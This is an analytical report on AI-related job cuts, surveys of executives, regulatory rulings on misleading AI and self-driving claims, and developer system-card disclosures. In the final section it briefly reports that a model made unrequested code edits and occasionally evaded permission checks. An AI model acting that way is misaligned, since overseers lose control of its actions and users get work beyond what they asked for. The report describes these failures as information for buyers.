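Many headlines presented this as a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski disagreed, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports him saying that AI was taking on more of the customer service work. On Klarna's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, he said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

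Klarna's workforce has stayed smaller, and in February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected it to shrink from 3,000 people to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs (Fortune (2026)). About 20% of employees leave each year, so if Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 within two years. Reaching that level in four years requires a fall of only about 10% a year, so Klarna could replace roughly half of the people who leave.

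Siemiatkowski's remark is good evidence that cost influenced how Klarna organised its customer service. Klarna may also have had investors in mind, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025. Companies preparing for such a sale benefit from showing that they can grow with fewer staff. The public record doesn't show how much these motives mattered compared with the assistant's measured results, and it contains no evidence that a product name or benchmark score drove the decision.

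### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying that the bank's investment in technology was making it easier and faster for customers to get help. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

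Even if that figure was right, it doesn't obviously justify 45 job cuts. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls a week would occupy about nine people working 38 hours each, or somewhat more with breaks and paperwork. Each call would have to take around 50 minutes to occupy 45 people. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, or had other reasons for the cuts.

Staff said calls were in fact rising. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, saying the bank had refused to be open about call volumes.

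The bank reversed the decision in August and apologised. It said in a statement, quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The employees could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave.

The bank admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, but not that the bot had failed. The union and the bank could both have been right about the calls. If customers had tried to make 3,000 more calls a week and the bot had handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. Neither the union's account nor the bank's statement is independent data.

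The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cost-cutting. The bank had at least cited an operating figure, but outsiders can't tell whether that figure led to the cuts or only helped to defend them. The dispute became public because the staff had a union that challenged the numbers. Other companies may have made similar mistakes without outsiders finding out.

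### Salesforce as its own customer

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relations, including an AI product called Agentforce. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". He said AI was handling about half of customer conversations and claimed that service quality hadn't changed (Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*).

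The staffing figures roughly fit the claim. If the total number of conversations stayed the same, 5,000 people were handling half of what 9,000 had handled, or about 10% fewer conversations each. That would leave them slightly more time per customer, which they would need if the AI took the easier questions. But people may also ask more questions when software answers immediately. Then some of the AI's half would be new conversations, and it would have replaced less than half of the earlier human work.

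Not all of the 4,000 people left the company. TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* reports that displaced support staff moved into areas such as sales and consulting. Benioff's figures cover 2025, so they can't show whether the smaller team was large enough in the longer run. His statement about quality is also Salesforce's own assessment of a product it sells.

Salesforce built Agentforce and had its own records of how it performed, so the name is unlikely to have misled the company. But the staffing cut is useful advertising. Benioff called Salesforce "customer zero" for Agentforce (ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*), and other companies might find a cut of 4,000 people more persuasive than a benchmark score. They would be wise to ask whether Salesforce had too many employees to begin with, since Benioff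 has admitted to hiring too many people during the pandemic, according to Quartz (2026).

### When AI's cost is the reason

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for layoffs. AI was the leading reason in March and April 2026, and employers had attributed 49,135 layoffs to it so far that year, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026), which reports these figures, points out that some of the layoffs were meant to help fund AI spending. Microsoft and Meta said they needed to cut staff to free up cash while building data centres.

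A company can lay people off to pay for data centres without believing that software can do their work. The number of layoffs "attributed to AI" therefore includes cuts by companies that needed the money as well as cuts by companies that trusted a claim about AI's ability.

### Did executives act on expected or demonstrated performance?

In January 2026, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan wrote in *Harvard Business Review* about the difference between staffing cuts based on actual use of AI and those based on its expected benefits. They surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries, and only 2% said their organisation had made large staff cuts tied to such use. Nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected future gains, according to the press release in HRTech Cube's *Study*.

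The report also claims that cuts made in anticipation of AI are "thirty times" as common as cuts from actual use. The ratio appears to come from dividing 60% by 2%, both from HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. But the 60% seems to cover actual and planned cuts of any size, while the 2% covers only large cuts already made. If another 20% of organisations had made small cuts after starting to use AI, the ratio would be less than three.

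"Anticipation" can also rest on different kinds of evidence. One executive may expect savings because of a product launch, another because of a successful trial in one department. The survey suggests that companies act before AI delivers savings, but it doesn't show that capability labels are the cause.

McKinsey's annual survey suggests that companies often don't make the cuts they expect. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total workforce within a year. A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% reported such a reduction, while 8% reported an increase and two-thirds reported little or no change. The results were similar among the 552 people who answered in both years. Even so, the share expecting a reduction over the following year rose to 39%.

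Other surveys give very different figures. An EY survey described in People Matters' *Nearly 20% firms actively reducing headcount as a direct result of AI* found that 17% of organisations were cutting staff. The magazine Chief Executive found that 31% of companies had already done so. *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say* (Zepeda, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of large companies using AI agents and other automation had reduced headcount.

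| Survey | Who answered | Share reporting a change |
|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 senior executives | Nearly 90% had cut or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI |
| Gartner, in Zepeda | 350 executives at companies worth or earning billions and already using AI or automation | 80% had cut headcount |
| Chief Executive | Companies in a benchmarking survey | 31% had cut headcount thanks to AI |
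| EY, in People Matters | Organisations worldwide | 17% were cutting headcount as a direct result of AI |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,521 people at organisations using AI | 14% said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce |

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions asked. A company that stops hiring for six months belongs in the first row, but it belongs in the last only if its total workforce shrinks and AI contributed. Gartner's 80% may include companies that cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The surveys also reached different people, and a chief executive may know about a planned cut before a middle manager does.

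Gartner found that the companies with the largest staff cuts had nearly the same financial returns as those with the smallest. Larger cuts may still have improved returns if the companies that made them were already in trouble.

Some employers that let people go because of AI later rehired. Careerminds research, cited in HRD's article on the Davenport and Srinivasan report, found that nearly a third of such employers had rehired for between 25% and 50% of the roles, and another 35.6% for more than half. Some leaders said that the tools had underperformed or needed more human insight than expected.

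### The jobs that companies never filled

A company can also reduce its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, as Klarna did, and most companies that do this never announce it. National employment figures reflect these decisions but don't show the reasons for them.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that companies had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

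The researchers describe AI as only a possible cause. They also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, when many companies hired more people than they needed. The timing is another reason for caution. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the white-collar decline began long before advances in AI threatened widespread job losses.

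The size of the gap depends on the years used to set the trend. The 1.5 million figure comes from extending the growth trend of 2005 to 2019, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the steady 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and finds a gap about twice as large. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, so the difference comes from the method rather than a dispute about whether hiring has slowed.

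Data on young workers connect the slowdown more closely to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the wider economy hardly changed. These percentages are relative to that average, so if entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of advertisements, an 8% fall would bring them to 18.4%.

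*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports larger effects on new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Even if AI caused all of these declines, they wouldn't show that labels had influenced employers. A company might hire fewer junior analysts because its existing staff already do the work with AI, or because its managers read that AI soon would. It might also postpone hiring because of general uncertainty. Merritt and colleagues suggested this was why their job-loss video lowered managers' staffing intentions.

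In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed corporate executives and found little evidence that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected cuts, while smaller ones expected modest gains. Routine clerical jobs were declining and relative demand for skilled technical staff was growing, so a company's workforce could change considerably even if its total headcount stayed the same.

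### How many people check the output?

Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce described their cuts as cuts to customer service staff. None of the figures above counts reviewers separately from staff who answer customers or take over when the software fails.

The surveys also don't show how many people check AI output, or for how many hours. Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether organisations had decided how and when a person needs to validate it. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) comes somewhat closer by reporting changes in jobs. In its survey, the share of companies reporting job losses because of AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains, and new positions to manage AI initiatives partly made up for the losses. Those positions could include checking AI output, but they could equally involve buying software or training staff.

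Unless companies report reviewers separately from other support staff, job cuts of the same size can hide different amounts of checking. Suppose two companies each reduce their support team from 100 people to 60. The first has all 60 answer customers and lets its AI system reply unchecked, while the second assigns 20 of the 60 to read the system's replies before customers see them. Both would announce a 40% cut, although the second has created 20 review jobs.

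The missing numbers also make claims about savings hard to judge. Klarna's figure of 853 agents' worth of work is gross. If 100 people were checking the assistant's answers, the net saving would be 753 agents, or more if the company no longer needed people it had employed to check human agents' work. Outsiders also can't apply the break-even rule without knowing what each review costs and how many errors reviewers catch.

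These cases don't show whether capability claims have led companies to employ fewer reviewers. To find out, researchers would need the number of review hours per 1,000 outputs before and after a company adopted a new system or renamed an existing one. They would also need the error rate in both periods, since a company whose system had improved could have good reason to cut review hours.

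## When have regulators found a product name or accuracy claim misleading?

Companies rarely have to disclose which claim persuaded them to buy an AI system, but regulators sometimes make sellers defend their claims. One of the longest such disputes is about the names Tesla gave its driver-assistance software, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The software steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, and a car counts as self-driving only at Level 3 or above.

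### Tesla and the California regulator

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, formally accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The accusations covered product names and a sentence on Tesla's website, which described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

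Tesla first argued that the DMV's complaint came too late, because the agency had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected its choice of words (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). Later it argued that it had disclosed the software's limits and that "capability", in the full name "Full Self-Driving Capability", referred to what the cars would do in future. In June 2024, administrative judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case but did not yet decide who was right (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

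After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a judge proposed a decision against Tesla, finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The California DMV adopted those findings on 16 December.

In consumer cases, California courts generally ask whether the words would probably mislead a significant share of reasonable buyers. The judge in the California DMV's case against Tesla faulted two product names for different reasons. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* quotes the judge as placing "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The name can be accurate, since an aircraft's autopilot also works under a pilot's supervision, but a car buyer can easily take it to mean that nobody needs to watch. "Full Self-Driving"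 has no such accurate meaning for a car that needs constant supervision, and the judge called it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension began. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that neither licence would be suspended.

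In the end, the only penalty was that Tesla had to change its wording. We can't tell from Tesla's sales how much the old wording had affected them, because Tesla changed the product and the price at almost the same time. In January it stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. In February it replaced the $8,000 one-time price of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription.

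### Tesla's lawsuit and the argument about warnings

Tesla sued the DMV to overturn the finding of false advertising. Its complaint is dated 13 February 2026, one day before the 60 days ran out. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that its marketing and manuals state repeatedly that the systems need constant supervision, and that nobody can buy or use them without seeing these warnings. It also argues that the DMV never produced evidence that any California consumers were actually confused. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in the suit.

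The finding that Tesla is trying to overturn rests on the opposite view of warnings, that a company can't fix a misleading name by contradicting it elsewhere. Tesla commissioned a poll for the hearing, and about a third of the buyers in it were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla on this subject. If the legal test is whether a significant share of buyers would be misled, a third is probably enough, though Tesla could fairly reply that two-thirds were not confused.

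Private buyers have had less success than the regulator. In a separate case, Tesla customers in California claim the company misled them by stating on its website that cars built since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed thousands of them to sue as a group. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out that order because the customers couldn't show that everyone in the group had seen the statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the court did not decide whether the statement was false. The customers have since asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

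Proving that a buyer saw an advertisement is hard because very few people keep a record of what they read before buying. The DMV didn't have to prove this, because a regulator can act against a misleading advertisement without showing who saw it.

Tesla has dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version of the software in April 2026 and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that by October Tesla's European websites were calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Comparing the two markets would not isolate the effect of the name, because the software, traffic laws and drivers also differ.

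### What drivers think the names mean

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested the names of five Level 2 systems. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) describes a 2018 telephone survey that asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers about two of the systems each, chosen at random. Interviewers gave the drivers the systems' names but not the makes of car or any description of what the systems did.

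IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot". For each of the other names ("Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist"), 33% or fewer thought so. Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others. "Autopilot" had the highest percentage for every behaviour the survey asked about.

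About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. But the word itself may not explain the whole gap. Autopilot had been in the news for years by 2018, and some people surely recognised it as Tesla's and answered based on what they had heard about the company.

Survey respondents also made the opposite mistake, which gets less attention. Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel if they keep looking at the road, but two-thirds or more of the people asked about it did not think that was safe. A name can make people underestimate a system as well as overestimate it, though underestimating it is much less dangerous for a driver.

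A 2018 survey by the motoring organisation AAA found that 40% of 1,003 American drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. But there is no comparison figure for a system with a more modest name, such as "Lane Helper", and 40% might have expected the same of that.

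Both surveys recorded only what people said. Nobody watched them drive.

### One car, two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study funded by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) observed 90 people from the Washington area as they drove about 31 miles of motorway with a Level 2 system. None had driven a car with such a system before. The car was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, but the researchers covered the logos and gave the system one of two invented names. Before the drive, half of the drivers learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what it could do. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

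Video cameras recorded the drivers' hands and feet, and the researchers analysed four two-minute stretches of each drive.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 54% | 70% |
| Drivers who knew afterwards that the system doesn't react to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
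| Drivers who thought the name exaggerated what the system could do | 11% | 42% |

Before the drive, people who had learned about AutonoDrive were more confident that it would avoid a collision in each of the eight dangerous situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. The real system probably wouldn't have done enough in most of those situations. These people were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving.

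These results are relevant to Tesla's defence because the warnings did teach drivers what they had to do. After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times, but many still had the wrong idea of what the car would do if they didn't. A company can therefore prove that its customers read the warning without proving that they understood the product. Recognising that the name was exaggerated did not help much either, since 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought it was, and the group as a whole remained overconfident.

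Singer and Jenness state that they cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the rest of the marketing. AutonoDrive's training video had a more energetic narrator, who read out the limitations quickly and in a flat voice, and its brochure showed a smiling driver with both hands behind their head. The study is therefore better evidence about a whole marketing campaign than about one word, and a buyer of office software usually sees a whole campaign too.

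The evidence that AutonoDrive drivers were less careful is also weaker than it looks. The system allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so doing so showed confidence and was not a mistake. The researchers did not report where drivers were looking, although the car's camera monitored this to warn inattentive drivers. The closest they came to testing attention was when the system reached the end of its mapped area and handed back control without notice. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. But with fewer than 40 people in each group, that is a difference of about six drivers, and the main test, which used a four-second limit, found no significant effect (p = 0.22). A researcher in the passenger seat could also tell slow drivers to take over, and some may have waited to be told.

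A German driving-simulator study provides better evidence on attention. Singer and Jenness report that Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave people introductory materials that either raised or lowered their trust in a simulated Level 3 car. People in the high-trust group looked away from the road for longer, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. The experiment changed how the car was described but not its name.

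### Experience corrects only what it tests

The evidence is mixed on whether drivers soon learn what their car can do. After half an hour on the road, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group in three of the eight collision situations, down from all eight. But the gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident, not because the AutonoDrive drivers became more realistic. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. Nothing had gone wrong on a quiet, dry road, and they seem to have assumed that the system could also handle situations it hadn't met.

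Singer and Jenness describe two earlier studies that help explain this. Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied 51 people using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. One group read an accurate description of the system, another read one that left out possible problems, and a third read one that added problems that didn't exist. Over three simulated drives in six weeks, their beliefs about the system became more accurate. The group whose description left out the problems ended up trusting the system least, so overstating what it could do reduced trust in it. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) had 15 people drive the same route on real roads ten times. The drivers tended to forget limitations that they had learned about in training but never met on the road.

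### An error rate of one in 100,000

Claims made to organisations are usually numerical. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries inside hospitals' patient records. According to Healthcare Dive, its advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading statements produced by an AI model) below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000. Both limits equal one in 100,000, so a hospital could only tell the two claims apart by learning what Pieces meant by "critical" and "severe".

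The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated after at least four large hospitals in the state began using the software. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The investigation ended in September 2024 with a settlement that his office called the first of its kind (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

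The settlement requires Pieces to define clearly any metric it uses in its advertising, according to *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, by the law firm Manatt. Pieces can instead have an independent auditor substantiate the figures, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye. The agreement runs for five years and includes no financial settlement.

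No court tested the allegation. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate was accurate. The case therefore shows what claim a regulator would challenge and what terms a seller would accept, but it doesn't establish that the rate was wrong.

An outsider would have found the advertised rate very hard to check. By the rule of three from Lijo's work on checking, a hospital that wanted to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000 would have to examine about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, this would take a clinician 25,000 hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised rate, up to 54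 of those would contain a severe hallucination, but experts would have to read an enormous number of the others to count them.

### "98 percent" accurate

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had stronger evidence against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

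A publisher that believed the advertisement and used the tool on 1,000 articles would expect 20 wrong verdicts but get about 470. A claimed error rate of 2% is also just below the 2.1% break-even rate in the earlier example of a company processing documents, so that company would have stopped reviewing altogether if it had relied on such a claim.

Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged, as part of its case, that the detector's model was built to classify only academic writing. A seller can measure accuracy honestly on one kind of text and still mislead a customer who needs to check another kind.

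The final order, which the FTC approved on 28 August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC annual reports for four years (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). What counts as competent evidence for an AI system is still unsettled. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect it to include information about how the seller trained and tested the model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

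### "Copilot" and the "robot lawyer"

Neither of those cases depended on a name. The closest thing to a ruling on a feature name for office software is a June 2025 review of Microsoft's advertising for Copilot by the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising that is part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. Companies follow the division's recommendations voluntarily, but it can refer those that refuse to the FTC.

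Microsoft advertised that between 67% and 75% of users said they were more productive after some weeks with Copilot. The reviewers accepted that users felt more productive, but not that this proved they were getting more done, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. A finance director who used such a figure to estimate salary savings would be treating users' opinions as a measure of their output.

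The reviewers also considered the name "Copilot", which Microsoft used for several features that did not all work the same way. They concluded that customers would not necessarily realise that one of these, Business Chat, could not do everything that Copilot did inside programs such as Word. They recommended that Microsoft disclose the limits clearly, but did not recommend changing the name. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations. "Copilot" therefore passed the kind of review that "Autopilot" failed, perhaps because the word implies that someone else is in charge.

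The closest case involving a role label is DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and an order issued in early 2025 bars it from claiming to match a professional without evidence. The FTC evidently read "lawyer" as a promise about quality. It is less clear how a regulator would read "teammate" or "digital employee", since neither is a profession with a standard of competence.

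### Testable claims and vague praise

American law requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a testable claim, such as "98 percent accurate", before making it. Lawyers call a boast that nobody could test, such as "the smartest assistant you will ever meet", puffery. It is generally lawful, on the theory that no reasonable buyer relies on it.

Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact in advertisements that compared specific ingredients. The pizza company still won because its rival had not shown that the comparison mattered to customers. Tesla's product names raised a similar issue because they appeared on a website beside a sentence about trips that required no action from the driver.

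Most capability labels can be sorted into testable claims and puffery. "49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0" can be tested by someone with access to the tasks and the same test conditions. "Welcome to the AGI era" is close to puffery, although OpenAI publishes a definition of AGI, which slightly weakens a puffery defence. Klarna's statement that its assistant did the work of 700 agents could be checked if Klarna released its assumptions.

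The distinction gives sellers an incentive to be vague. A company that publishes a precise error rate takes a greater legal risk than one that merely calls its product an "AI employee", even though the error rate tells buyers more. The experiments on wording outside driving don't support the law's assumption that vague words have no influence, but they don't refute it either, because many of them found no effect. Regulators ask whether a claim is likely to mislead, so a ruling against a seller can't be used to estimate how many buyers acted differently because of the claim.

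### How far this applies to professional buyers

Unlike a car buyer, a hospital or a bank can run a trial, ask for the test data, hire a consultant and refuse to sign. People in the IIHS survey had only a name to go on, and labels seem to influence people most in that situation. The 15-point gap between "Autopilot" and the other names is therefore probably a poor guide to how a purchasing department that has seen three demonstrations would react to "agent" or "copilot".

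The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group from the point of view of a reasonable member of that group, so a figure that would mislead a patient might not count as misleading to a hospital's technology director. Yet the buyers in the Texas case were hospitals, which are among the most professional buyers.

Trials are also least useful for checking claims of very low error rates. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 of its own summaries before buying. If the true rate of severe errors is one in 10,000, ten times the rate Pieces advertised, there is still a 90% chance that the trial will find none. Even at a hundred times the advertised rate, the chance of finding none is 37%. A hospital would therefore have learned almost nothing about Pieces from such a trial. A few dozen texts would have been enough to expose Workado's claim, because its tool was wrong about half the time. A trial that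 finds no errors may also make buyers more confident about exactly the cases it didn't include.

Contracts can give buyers some of the protection that trials can't. Based on the terms that Pieces accepted in Texas, a hospital could ask what the seller counts as a severe error, how it calculated the error rate and who else has checked it. The hospital could then write the definition into the contract, with a right to audit and a refund if the rate turns out higher than claimed. A business buyer would also find it easier than Tesla's customers did to prove what it had been told, since it usually has the sales presentation on file. A five-person medical practice that buys online on the seller's standard terms has little of this protection, and its position is much closer to a consumer's.

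The driving studies apply best to the people who check the output, who are usually not the people who negotiate the contract. Pieces advertised that its software drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". A nurse who signs a summary may know only the product's name, perhaps the slogan, and an instruction to check everything. Nearly all the drivers in the AAA Foundation study had understood a similar instruction.

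The comparison with driving is limited because a driver has only seconds to notice a mistake and can't go back to check, while a nurse can reread a summary and a manager can send back an invoice. Companies can also test their reviewers, for example by planting known errors in a few documents each month and counting how many they catch, which nobody could safely do with drivers on a public road.

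## What do developers disclose beyond the headline, and does it change decisions?

The largest AI developers already publish many of the details a business buyer could ask for before signing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026, it published an announcement and a system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) opens by calling them "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work" and estimates that Fable 5.1 will cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. News coverage added benchmark scores, such as the 55.8% TechSpot reported on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 42% for Fable 5.

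Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models is more than 200 pages long. About 40 pages cover what the models can do, and only about five cover office work such as legal drafting and searching financial documents. Most of the rest deal with safety, including hacking, biological weapons and misuse.

The card gives a more mixed picture of coding than the announcement's opening line. On FrontierCode 1.1, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% at medium effort, while the older Fable 5 scored 53.5% at a higher setting. (Effort controls how much computation a model spends on a task.) Anthropic explains that at high effort Fable 5.1 made more small changes nobody had asked for, such as editing a comment in a neighbouring file, and the benchmark counts any change outside the task as a failure. This explanation is more useful to an engineering manager than the score, because reviewers can then check for unrequested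 edits.

### What a company planning human review needs

The table lists four things a company would want to know before deciding how much of a model's work to check.

| What the company needs | What the system card contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by task | Scores on more than 30 benchmarks, including legal work and business workflows | Results for each of the 24 areas of law in the legal benchmark, and how serious the errors were |
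| Test conditions | Effort settings, tools, graders and the use of safeguards | Results with the company's own documents and settings |
| Known failures | Unrequested code changes, overconfident answers and rare evasion of permission checks | The share that the company's own reviewers would catch |
| Consistency across tries | Averages over several tries, and the spread of results on some coding and science tests | How often the model completes the same legal task on every try |

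The test conditions a developer reports can matter more than the choice of model. Fable 5.1 answered 42.6% of questions about specialised charts correctly from the images alone, and 86.2% when it could crop the images and run code. A company that doesn't set up those tools could get about half the advertised performance on such charts. Developers can't disclose everything a buyer needs to know, however, because they don't know the buyer's documents or reviewers.

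Scores also depend on the form of the documents. On the harder part of OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Databricks, the company behind the benchmark, supplied images of the pages instead, and Fable 5 scored 57.9%. The two models are the same apart from their safeguards, so most of the gap probably comes from reading images. A company that works with scanned invoices should expect a score closer to the lower figure.

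Safeguards can also lower a score. Mythos 5.1 reached 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about five points more than the version on general sale. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article about Fable 5, points out that a score with the safeguards off describes a product the public can't use. A score with the safeguards on may go out of date, because Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

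Information on consistency is useful where it exists, because an average score doesn't show how success rates vary between tasks. Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, but on about two-thirds of the tasks, any given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. A company whose work has the same pattern can learn a lot from a few trials. A model that succeeds at least 80% of the time on a task has at least a 51% chance of getting three tries out of three right, compared with less than 1% for a model that succeeds at most 20% of the time. But a model that passes this test could still fail the task one time in five.

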